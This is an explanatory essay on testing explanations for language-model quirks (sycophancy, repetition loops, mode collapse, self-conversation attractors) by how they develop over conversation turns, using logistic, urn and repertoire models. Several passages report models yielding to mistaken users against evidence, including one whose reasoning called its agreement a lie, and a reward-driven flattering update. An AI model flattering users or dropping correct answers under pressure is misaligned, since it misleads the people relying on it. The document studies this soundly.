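# Testing Explanations of Odd Language-Model Behavior by How It Changes Over a Conversation

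## The behaviors, the three explanations and how a conversation unfolds

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model whose developer has trained it to answer messages. Chat models have some odd habits. They agree with users who are wrong, get stuck repeating a sentence, and return to a handful of favorite words and stories. Two copies left talking to each other tend to end up in much the same strange conversation, whatever they started with. Each habit has several plausible explanations, which often all predict that the habit will appear but differ more on when. One explanation might predict that a habit starts small and builds on itself, while another predicts that it is at full strength in the first reply. An experimenter can therefore work out what each explanation predicts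 for the behavior's trajectory, which is its measured values, in order, over the turns of a conversation. The experimenter can then find where the predicted trajectories differ and run controlled conversations there.

This method has no settled name or founding paper, and its parts come from several fields. The idea of an attractor, a state that a system reaches from different starting points and then stays in, comes from dynamical systems, the mathematics of applying the same rule repeatedly. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until a patient relapses or dies, is also well suited to studying the time until a model gives up a correct answer. Measures of repetition and variety come from research on text generation. Ko and Geiping (2026) come close to the general idea in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, where they contrast their interest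 in how a debate between models develops with earlier work on the outcomes of such debates.

### How a chat model produces a conversation

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text it can read when it writes its next reply. The model uses the context to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A step called decoding then picks one token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the context, and the process repeats.

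*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy case of a customer-service system whose context reads "refund order please" and which has four possible next tokens. The model gives 64% to looking up the order, 20% to escalating the case, 14% to asking for clarification and 2% to denying the request. More than a third of runs begin with something other than the look-up, and those runs may unfold quite differently. One transcript is therefore weak evidence about a model, and an experimenter has to run the same opening message enough times to see how the conversations vary.

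Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores and a high one narrows them. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the probability of the look-up is 64% at temperature 1, rises to 87% at temperature 0.5, and falls to 45% at temperature 2. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token. Experimenters can't change the temperature on some current models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request with a non-default temperature returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.

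A conversation is the same loop on a larger scale. A turn is one message and the model's reply or, when two models talk, one message from either. After each turn, the application adds the reply and the next message to the context and sends the whole context back to the model, which otherwise has no record of the conversation. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request as "independent and stateless". The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, do not change during the conversation.

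When a model flatters more at turn 20 than at turn 1, the only differences are the nineteen additional turns in its context and random variation in sampling. The model has not learned to flatter in between. The experimenter can also edit the context, for instance by deleting the model's earlier replies or replacing them with someone else's, and see whether the behavior changes.

However, the context can differ from the transcript on the screen. Many models write out reasoning before they reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that newer Claude models keep this reasoning in the context on later turns by default, while older ones drop it. Developers can also have the server summarize the early part of a long conversation to make room. A sudden shift in behavior at turn 40 might happen only because a summary has just replaced the first thirty turns.

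The weights come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer usually starts by training the base model on examples of ideal responses. The developer then has the model write its own responses, rates them with reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. Some reward signals are based on whether an answer is correct, and others on what people like. The second kind often comes from another model, trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies a person would prefer.

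### The four behaviors

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the evidence does not justify it. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with other models for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly answered that the sensors detect metal. It still said so at turn 9 but gave in at turn 12, where its written reasoning described agreeing as a lie.

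A model that reverses its answer is being sycophantic if it yields to pressure, but not if it responds to new evidence. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the model first says that nothing proves intent, then calls the delay deliberate because the team lead demands support, it has yielded to pressure. If the team lead instead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its answer. A test that counts every reversal as sycophancy can't distinguish these cases.

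In a repetition loop, a model gets stuck repeating the same words or steps. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a competition problem about pairing the letters A to L into two-letter words. At temperature zero, the model began sensibly, then kept re-deriving the fact that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order, and finally repeated lines such as "the word is the pair sorted" without end. This all happened within a single reply, so it often makes more sense to track a loop by the number of repetitions so far than by the number of turns.

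Mode collapse is output concentrated on a few typical answers where many would be acceptable, and it is hard to see in any single reply. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports results for six models on a test of divergent thinking that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of 1.1 million poems by 16 models, found heavy reliance on stock words, openings and rhymes, but also a long tail of much more varied work, so the models could write unusual poems but seldom did.

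In self-conversation, two copies of the same model talk to each other, and the conversation can end in odd ways. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a February 2026 Alignment Forum post by the user aryaj with Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, describes what happened when two copies of GPT-5.2 were asked to talk about climbing. The copies began with training advice, drifted into how difficulty grades compare between gyms, and ended by repeatedly sending each other "Grades are local." Other models ended in farewells that never concluded, and the best-known case is a "spiritual bliss" state that Anthropic reported in its Claude models. End states can also be looser than a verbatim loop. Ko and Geiping found that debates between copies of one model settled into a region of similar style and content, which was distinct from other models' regions but still had plenty of variation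 inside it.

### The three explanations

According to the feedback amplification explanation, a behavior grows because the model's earlier outputs stay in its context and make similar outputs more likely. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so if a passage has repeated a sentence three times, a fourth repetition is a reasonable prediction. Scott Alexander illustrates the general effect in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* with an image generator that is asked to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce its own copy, and so on hundreds of times. A distortion too slight to notice in one copy eventually takes over the whole image.

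Repertoire exhaustion is the explanation that a model repeats itself or changes register because it has used up most of what it readily produces on a subject, although its weights are unchanged. For example, if a user keeps asking for another reason to visit Lisbon, the first ten may come easily, but by the fortieth the model must find an obscure reason, reword an old one, or change the subject. The closest accounts in the literature concern loops. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Ivgi and colleagues in which a model that cannot identify a plausible continuation falls back on text it has already produced. This resembles running out of material, but a model can also fail to find a next step because the problem is too hard for it, even without a long conversation.

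The reward-shaping explanation is that training on rewards or human preferences produced the behavior. ("Reward shaping" is also the name of an unrelated technique that speeds up reinforcement learning with bonus rewards.) *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes how this could happen with sycophancy. If the people who compare replies tend to prefer the one that agrees with the user, the learned reward will score agreement above correction, and training on that reward can make the model more agreeable than the base model. A public example came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT markedly more flattering and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been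 keeping sycophancy in check.

Rewards are only one way that training can create a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's stock story, with a lighthouse and a character named Elias, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model could learn that story by imitation alone. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity among model outputs to base models, before any preference training. So a habit in the first reply suggests that some kind of training produced it, but other evidence is needed to show that rewards were responsible.

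All three explanations can be partly true of the same behavior. Training can set a tendency that feedback then enlarges. Pipis and colleagues describe loops this way, with errors in what the model learned starting the loop and its growing confidence in text it has already repeated acting as a catalyst. In *Circular Reasoning* (2026), an impasse in the reasoning sets off loops that then reinforce themselves, which looks more like exhaustion followed by feedback. The Alignment Forum post has evidence of a similar mixture from self-conversations by the open model Olmo at several checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. At one checkpoint from training on example responses, all the test conversations fell into word-for-word cycles. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five ended in short, meditative messages about being present. The conversations needed some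 turns to reach these endings, so the context mattered, but training had changed which ending they reached. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only a handful of conversations per checkpoint. But it suggests that for many behaviors it is better to ask how much each explanation contributes, and at which turns, than to ask which one is right.

### Why a final rate cannot choose between them

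Most tests of these habits report one number, such as the share of conversations in which the model had given in by the end. That number doesn't show how the behavior changed during the conversation. In an invented example, three systems each show some unwanted behavior in 80% of conversations at turn 10.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 4 | Turn 7 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 7% | 23% | 80% |
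| System B | 10% | 55% | 73% | 80% |
| System C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

System A's rate grows by about half each turn. System B's rate rises more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 85%, closing about a quarter of the remaining gap each turn. System C's rate stays constant. All three have the same rate at turn 10, so a test that measures only turn 10 can't distinguish them.

One would expect the rate to accelerate if each occurrence made the next one more likely. A fast rise that levels off could come from a stock of fresh material that runs down quickly at first, and a high, flat line suggests a habit the model had before the conversation began. These readings are rough, since a rate driven by feedback also has to level off as it nears 100%. The shapes also matter in practice, because ending every conversation after turn 3 would hold the behavior to about 5% in System A and 44% in System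 B but would not reduce it in System C.

Something similar happens with real models. In one part of their study, Tang and colleagues had a simulated user ask for advice with a question that assumed a stereotype, then defend the stereotype for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 had endorsed the stereotype in 9% of conversations by turn 5 and 21% by the end, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from zero to 20%. With 100 conversations per model, the one-point gap at the end could easily be chance, but the nine-point gap at turn 5 is unlikely to be. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every reply, which may have affected its own score. These rates are cumulative, meaning they count every conversation in which the model has yielded so far, so they can only rise. They have to be read differently from the invented rates, because even a model with the same small chance of yielding at every turn would produce a rising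 curve that gradually flattens.

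## Feedback amplification and the curve it predicts

Feedback should make a trait accelerate at first, as in System A. The growth must then slow down, because one more turn at that pace would take System A from 80% to 120%. The simplest equation with both acceleration and slowdown is the logistic equation, which Pierre François Verhulst developed between 1838 and 1847 to describe population growth. Applying it to conversations is only an illustration, but each of its terms has a natural meaning there.

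### The logistic curve

Let x be the share of replies at a given turn that show some trait, such as flattery. An experimenter can estimate x by running the same conversation many times and counting. The logistic equation is

growth in x per turn = r · x · (1 − x)

The factor x represents the examples in the context, since a model that has rarely flattered has little flattery to continue. The factor (1 − x) represents the room left for growth, since only replies that lack the trait can acquire it. The growth rate r measures how strongly the existing examples influence later replies. With r = 0.5, a rare trait becomes about 1.6 times as common each turn.

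To find the curve, treat the turn number t as continuous and move everything that involves x to one side, which gives dx / (x(1 − x)) = r dt. The left side equals dx/x + dx/(1 − x), and integrating both sides gives

ln(x / (1 − x)) = ln(x₀ / (1 − x₀)) + r·t

where x₀ is the share at turn 0. The quantity on the left is the log-odds of the trait. It rises by the same amount, r, every turn, so logistic growth is a straight line on a log-odds scale. Solving for x turns the line into an S-shaped curve:

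x(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − x₀) / x₀) · e^(−r·t))

The trait appears in half of all replies when the log-odds are zero, at t = ln((1 − x₀) / x₀) / r. With r = 0.5, a trait that starts in 2% of replies reaches half at t = ln(49) / 0.5, or about turn 7.8, and one that starts in 4% reaches half at t = ln(24) / 0.5, or about turn 6.4.

| Share at turn 0 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Turn 12 | Turn 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
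| 2% | 13% | 53% | 89% | 98% |
| 4% | 24% | 69% | 94% | 99% |

Starting at 2%, the trait gains only about one percentage point in the first turn. Growth is fastest at 50%, where x(1 − x) peaks at 0.25 and the trait gains 12.5 points per turn. It then slows toward the ceiling. Doubling the starting share moves the curve about 1.4 turns earlier without changing its shape or ceiling.

Feedback amplification predicts how the onset depends on the trait's starting share of the context. An experimenter could vary that share by planting the trait in more or fewer of the model's earlier replies. As long as the trait is still rare, each doubling of the starting share should make the onset earlier by the same number of turns, ln(2) / r.

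The equation can't explain how a trait first appears, since a trait that starts at exactly 0% stays there. Training, the user or a chance sample has to supply the first instance. Holding r constant is also a simplification. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) measured repeated text and found that the log-odds of another repetition rose steeply at first and then slowly, not in the straight line that a constant r predicts.

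Chance in the early turns also makes the runs diverge. If the model happens to flatter the user at turn 2 in one run but not until turn 6 in another, flattery will start building earlier in the first. The runs should therefore differ most in the middle of the climb, when flattery has risen sharply in some but not in others, and converge again near the ceiling. The average of many such runs rises more gradually than any one of them, so an experimenter who looks only at the average will underestimate how abrupt the change is.

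### Feedback that levels off

Feedback does not have to take over a conversation. Suppose the share at the next turn is

x(next) = a + g·x

Here a is the share of replies that would show the trait with no earlier examples in the context, and g is how much of the current share carries over through the context. The share x stops changing when x(next) equals x, which happens at x = a / (1 − g) as long as g is below 1. With a = 0.05 and g = 0.8, the share settles at 0.25, which is five times what it would be without feedback, though three quarters of replies still don't show the trait.

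Starting from zero, the share rises to 5%, 9%, 12%, 15% and 17%, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to its settling level each turn. The curve slows from the start and has no S shape. It looks like System B's curve, so this pattern could come from feedback as well as from exhaustion. Researchers have fitted settling levels of this kind to real conversations. If g is 1 or more, there is no settling level, and the share climbs until it reaches a ceiling that this equation leaves out.

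The effect of a larger dose fades here. If the experimenter raises the starting share by 20 percentage points, 16 of them remain after one turn and about 2 after ten. Chance differences between runs fade in the same way, so the runs stay within a limited range around one level.

In some models, the strength of the feedback also determines how many end states there are. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, modeled a user who is torn between a delusional and a realistic view while talking to a flattering assistant. The assistant echoes whichever view is ahead, which pushes the user further toward it, while the user's own skepticism pulls back toward the middle. When the two views start out equally attractive, weak feedback leaves the user undecided. Above a threshold, the undecided state becomes unstable and two end states appear, one favoring each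 view.

Ghosh and colleagues simulated 50 runs in which the user began almost undecided, with strong feedback and some random noise. Some runs ended in the delusional state and others in the realistic one. The average across such runs can fall between the two groups and describe none of the runs. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for sycophancy by starting several separate conversations from a nearly neutral position and checking whether the assistant supports opposite conclusions in them. Their model is purely theoretical and tracks the user's belief rather than the assistant's replies, but the same test would work for a trait of the assistant.

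### Feedback that locks each run into its own state

A Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another ball of the same color. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, reports that the share of red balls settles in every run, but at a random level. Economists call this "lock-in". When the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

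As an analogy, suppose a user keeps asking a model for short stories, and the model sets each one either at sea or in a forest. The two settings are equally likely for the first story. After one sea story, the chance of another is two thirds, and after two it is three quarters. Each further story changes the odds by less because it is a smaller share of all the stories so far. One conversation might settle at 90% sea stories and another at 30% only because their first few stories happened to differ.

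The average share across runs stays at one half because, as *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) notes, the expected share after the next draw always equals the current share. An experimenter who plotted only the average would see a flat line like System C's and might conclude that the context had no effect. The effect appears in the spread across runs, where the standard deviation of the share is about 17 percentage points after one draw and 26 after ten, and approaches 29. So a dose given at the start has a permanent effect, and most of the divergence happens early.

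The starting balls represent the tendencies a model has from training. Starting with ten balls of each color reduces the final standard deviation from 29 points to about 11, because each new ball changes the mix less.

The outcome depends heavily on the strength of the reinforcement. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* describes urns in which a color's weight grows faster than its number of balls. If the weight grows fast enough, for instance as the square of the number of balls, every draw is eventually the same color. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a similar effect in a model of a recommendation system with one user and two items. The user's clicks stay balanced if reinforcement is weaker than proportional and end up on one item if it is stronger.

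A small push the other way can eventually undo lock-in. In Friedman's urn, each draw adds balls of both colors, but more of the color drawn. Pemantle points out that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn color and one of the other, the share of each color still approaches one half in every run. However, a short calculation shows that after a million draws, the runs would on average have closed only about 3% of the gap to one half that remained after the first draw. This urn would therefore look locked in over a 50-turn conversation.

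### Iterated learning and the return to the prior

In other processes, the starting point quickly stops mattering. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies chains of learners as a model of how languages change over generations. The first learner hears some sentences, infers which language they came from, and speaks that language to the second learner, who does the same for the third. All learners have the same prior, the probability they give each language before hearing anything. Each learner uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to update these probabilities, then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities.

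Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a late learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard. If one learner's language follows the prior, the next learner hears sentences exactly as often as it would have predicted in advance. Averaged over those sentences, its updated probabilities equal its prior, so its own language also follows the prior. A chain that starts elsewhere approaches the prior because the prior influences every learner, while the initial sentences count as evidence only once.

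A numerical example with two languages shows how this relates to damped feedback. Suppose a learner adopts language A 90% of the time after hearing an A speaker and 30% of the time after hearing a B speaker. If x is the chance that the current learner speaks A, then

x(next) = 0.9·x + 0.3·(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6·x

This is the earlier equation with a = 0.3 and g = 0.6, and it settles at 0.75, the prior probability of A. Chains that start with a B speaker go from 0% to 30%, 48% and then 59%, while chains that start with an A speaker go from 100% to 90%, 84% and then 80%.

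Late in the process, about three quarters of the chains are in A and one quarter in B, so they still differ at any one moment. But each chain keeps switching and spends about three quarters of its time in A in the long run. In a Pólya urn, by contrast, each run keeps its own mix permanently. An experimenter could check whether a run's mix in turns 21 to 40 predicts its mix in turns 61 to 80. The earlier mix should predict the later one well if the process resembles an urn, and hardly at all if it resembles this chain.

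If a chat model behaved like these learners, its end state would reveal tendencies it had before the conversation began, even if they took thirty turns to become visible.

The result depends on its assumptions. If two languages are "sinks", which a chain can enter but never leave, where the chain ends depends on where it started. If learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random, the outcome also depends on how much each learner hears. *Iterated Learning* (2007) reports an experiment in which people learned mathematical functions from one another's answers. The chains converged on the learners' biases, as the theory predicts.

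Language models can violate the assumptions. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, showing them only the previous version each time. When the models always output the top-scoring token, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle of sentences. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced more distinct sentences before any repeat. As Geng and colleagues note, nothing guarantees that all such chains approach a single distribution.

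An ordinary conversation also differs from these chains because a chat model can usually read everything it has said so far, while a learner in a chain hears only its predecessor. In this respect, a conversation is more like an urn from which the first ball is never removed. The opening turns might therefore have a longer influence in a chat than the theory of iterated learning suggests.

### Removing or rewriting the model's own replies

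Feedback can produce an S-shaped curve, a slowing curve or a flat average, so the shape alone is weak evidence of feedback. Editing the context is a stronger test. If the model's earlier outputs drive the growth, removing them or rewriting them without the trait should stop it, even if the conversation has just as many turns. In the damped example, the share should fall from 25% back to 5%. If training alone produced the trait, the edit should make little difference.

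Rewriting the model's earlier replies is a better test than deleting them. Deletion might also help a model that has run out of fresh material, because it could reuse the old material without appearing to repeat itself. A careful rewrite would remove the trait but keep every point the model has made, so the material would still be used up. The trait should then stop growing if feedback caused the growth, and keep growing if the cause was a lack of fresh material.

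*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to this test that includes a full trajectory. Nine models played the controller in a 36-turn conversation, replying to a fixed script of a real pilot's messages. Each model saw either its own earlier replies or the real controller's, depending on the condition. With the most heavily scripted of five prompts, similarity to the real controller fell within the first ten turns and never recovered when the models saw their own replies, but stayed flat when they saw the controller's. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff when it saw its own replies, but got the handoff right when it saw the controller's.

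With the three lightest prompts, the two curves were nearly the same, so a model's own replies are not always harmful. Replacing the models' replies with real ones added good examples as well as removing bad ones, which makes it hard to say how much of the recovery came from breaking the feedback. The models also copied the real controller's habit of giving wind and pressure readings but made up the numbers, so rewriting the history can start a new habit while removing an old one.

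In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and wrote artificial histories in which a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The higher that fraction, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Conversation length could not explain this, because it was the same for every fraction. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse as the errors increased. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not lose accuracy, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues observed that the reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which fits the idea that feedback occurs only when the model uses its past output.

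*The Cost of Failure* (2026) used a tighter control on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. It started agents from the same half-finished task and inserted either failed actions that changed nothing or neutral turns of equal length. One failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral turns also lowered the success rate somewhat, but the content of the failures accounted for an additional 1.9 to 3.8 points, so the experiment would have overstated the feedback without the neutral turns as a comparison.

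Removing replies has given more mixed results. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for cases in which GPT-5.2 had carried over an error or a mistaken assumption from an earlier reply. They then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the answers again. The carried-over mistakes disappeared in all 96 cases in the three most common categories. This is weak evidence, since an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there. The filler also affected at least one of the new answers, in which GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier "unrelated garbage text". More convincingly, Huang and colleagues found that removing earlier replies recovered some of the accuracy that models lose when a math problem is given in pieces over several turns.

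Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a broader version with five models and six kinds of task. They replayed the user's messages and replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful work. On tasks graded right or wrong, the change fixed 51% of failures but broke 15% of successes. These scores measure final performance rather than how a habit changes over a conversation, so they don't test the growth prediction directly. But they show that overall improvement after removal is too crude a criterion, and that the experimenter should measure the particular trait.

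Some of those changes could also come from regenerating the answer. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their single-reply edits at temperature zero, and only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs. A removal test therefore needs a control that regenerates the answer from the unedited conversation.

Planted replies can also mislead. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) found that including a failed move in the context made the model more likely to choose that move if it would rarely have done so otherwise, but less likely if the move was a mistake it was already likely to make. An experimenter who plants an unusual trait may therefore measure how readily the model copies strange text, and learn little about whether its own habits grow. Planting replies that the same model produced in other runs would be safer.

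Finally, an earlier reply can have effects outside the model's own messages. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) makes this point about agents, whose mistakes can persist in their environment after someone deletes the record of them. In a chat, a reply's effects can persist in the user's messages. If a user has thanked the model for its praise, removing the praise leaves the thanks in the context, and the model may respond to the thanks by flattering again.

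## Repertoire exhaustion and the curve it predicts

A model can also become repetitive without its earlier replies influencing its later ones. In the Lisbon example, the user keeps asking for reasons to visit, and the model might have 50 that it readily gives. The more of them it has given, the more likely the next one is to be a repeat. How quickly repeats build up depends on the model's repertoire, which is the set of distinct items it produces on a subject, each with a probability. An item can be an idea, a phrase or a conversational move, such as thanking the user.

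The size of a repertoire depends on what the experimenter counts as an item. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models to list theorems 30,000 times. GPT-4o named 702 if only names containing "theorem" counted, and 974 if lemmas, laws, formulas and the like counted too. A conversation can also run short of one kind of item but not another. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds. The vocabulary kept growing, but the effective number of topics, a measure of how widely the talk was spread, fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

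The experimenter therefore has to choose a unit that fits the question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) tested whether rewording a prompt produces more varied ideas or only more varied wording. Claude Fable 5 sorted the responses by main idea. Among responses that fit a recurring idea, the share expressing the most common one fell from 48% to about 34%, so rewording the prompt did produce more varied ideas.

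### Repeats from independent draws

Suppose each reply supplies one item, drawn at random regardless of what came before. If an item has probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and t draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^t. The chance that it has appeared at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^t. Adding these chances over all the items gives the expected number of distinct items after t draws:

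D(t) = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^t]

With 50 equally likely items, p is 0.02 for each, and the formula becomes D(t) = 50 · (1 − 0.98^t). The chance that the next item is a repeat equals the share of the 50 that have already appeared.

| Draws so far | Expected distinct items | Chance that the next is a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 100 | 43 | 87% |
| 200 | 49 | 98% |

The repeat rate rises fastest at the start, and each draw closes 2% of the remaining gap to 100%. This is the same equation as for damped feedback, with a = 0.02 and g = 0.98, even though no reply has influenced any other.

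The model's hundredth draw comes from the same distribution as its first, so repeats become more common only because there are more earlier items to match. Some growth in repetition is therefore normal even without shared context. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, cleared the conversation between requests and still found that 4% to 34% of late items nearly duplicated early ones, depending on the subject.

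*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a small, real example of an accumulation curve. Four models solved the same 20 math problems three times. Together they used 144 distinct strategies in the first run, then added 23 in the second and 10 in the third, for a total of 177. If the gains kept shrinking by the same ratio, the total would level off at about 185, but three points are too few to show that it would level off at all.

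### When the model avoids repeating itself

In an ordinary chat, the model can read its earlier replies, and a request for another reason discourages it from repeating one. If it avoided repeats perfectly, it would give 50 different reasons in a row. At the fifty-first request, it would have to repeat itself, invent something or change the subject. The repeat rate would stay at zero for 50 turns and then jump.

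An experimenter could still see signs of the jump before it happens. If some reasons are more likely than others, the likely ones will tend to come first, and later ones will tend to be more obscure. An experimenter could test this by measuring how often each reason comes up first in fresh conversations, then checking whether the long conversation moves from the common reasons to the rare ones.

Partial avoidance gives a curve between these extremes. Suppose the model avoids nine out of ten repeats by drawing again. The chance of a repeat is then 0.1·u / (1 − 0.9·u), where u is the share of the repertoire already used. With 50 equally likely reasons, that chance is about 2% after 10 draws, 9% after 25, a little over 40% after 50 and about 75% after 60. This curve accelerates and then levels off, much like the logistic curve, so an S shape does not prove feedback.

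Avoiding repeats within a conversation does not prevent them between conversations. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with separate sessions of a model, each producing ten ideas. Within a session, the model reached new categories of idea at almost exactly the same rate as a person, but the first ideas from different sessions were much more alike than those from different people. A model can therefore seem varied to each user while giving all of them similar answers.

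### Repertoires with no clear end

Real repertoires usually have a few very common items and a long tail of rare ones. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, for example, Matthews and Hamilton found that the top 1% of a model's rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all the pairs it used.

Suppose the list of items never ends, and each item's probability is inversely proportional to the square of its rank. The most common item then accounts for 61% of draws, the second 15% and the third 7%. The figures below compare the chance that the next item is new in this example and the earlier one.

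| Draws so far | 50 equally likely items | Endless list with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | 13% | 7% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 3.5% |

The model with the endless list repeats itself much more at first, because it picks a few items far more often than the rest, but it never runs out of new ones. Frequent early repeats are therefore poor evidence of a small repertoire.

This pattern is related to Heaps' law, an empirical rule that the number of distinct words in a text grows as a power of its length. For English, the exponent is typically between 0.4 and 0.6. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) gives the mathematics behind such growth. If the probability of the item at rank j falls as j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, the number of distinct items after t draws grows as t^α and the chance of a new one falls as t^(α − 1).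 In the example, α is 0.5, so four times as many draws yield twice as many distinct items and halve the chance of a new one. The repertoire never runs out, so exhaustion alone does not explain why a sudden change came at a particular turn.

Words in a conversation are also not drawn independently. In rounds 801 to 1,000, the models that Kong and colleagues studied introduced 0.70 new words per 100, twice the 0.35 expected from independent draws with the same word frequencies. Part of this gap arises because the simulation drew only from words that appeared in the conversation and would miss some by chance, so it had to end with fewer distinct words than the conversation.

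### Estimating the items not yet seen

To predict when a model will run out of new items, an experimenter needs to know how large its repertoire is, including items that have not appeared yet. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. Both can count the items seen only once or twice, because if there are many of these, many others have probably not appeared at all.

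Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one such method during their wartime codebreaking. If f₁ items appeared exactly once in n draws, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw is new is f₁ / n. This works because the last of the n draws was new exactly when its item appears only once in the sample. Since the draws are independent and their order is arbitrary, the chance of this is the expected value of f₁ / n. The chance that the next draw is new is about the same, because one more draw makes little difference.

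Anne Chao's 1984 estimator also uses f₂, the number of items that appeared exactly twice, and puts the number of unseen items at f₁² / (2·f₂). This is close to the true number on average when all items are equally likely, but tends to be too low when they aren't, because very rare items almost never appear in the sample.

After 50 draws from 50 equally likely reasons, about 32 distinct reasons should have appeared, 19 of them once and 9 twice. Good-Turing gives a 38% chance that the next reason is new, and the true figure is 36%. Chao's formula gives 20 unseen reasons, for a total of 52. For the endless list after 100 draws, however, it gives a total of about 27.

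More draws can help distinguish the two cases. For the 50 equally likely items, the share of distinct items that have appeared only once falls from 58% after 50 draws to 31% after 100 and 7% after 200. For the endless list, the share stays near one half.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses Good-Turing to estimate how many different meanings a language model's answers to a question can have, since a simple count from a small sample tends to be too low. Li, Xin and colleagues used a smoothed version and estimated that GPT-4o could name 1,189 theorems and GPT-3.5 could name 1,064, although in the sample GPT-3.5 had named 868 and GPT-4o 702.

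Those totals are less certain than they look. Li, Xin and colleagues extrapolated to 100 times as many draws as they had. Their predictions closely matched the true counts in held-out data, but they tested them only up to three times as many draws. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) shows that, without further assumptions, reliable prediction is possible only up to a multiple of the sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size.

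These estimators also assume independent draws, so they are unreliable for a single conversation in which the model avoids repeats. If the model has given 50 different reasons, each has appeared once, and Good-Turing would estimate a 100% chance that the next reason will be new, even if the model has none left. It would be better to estimate the repertoire from many fresh conversations, then use that estimate to predict what happens in a long one.

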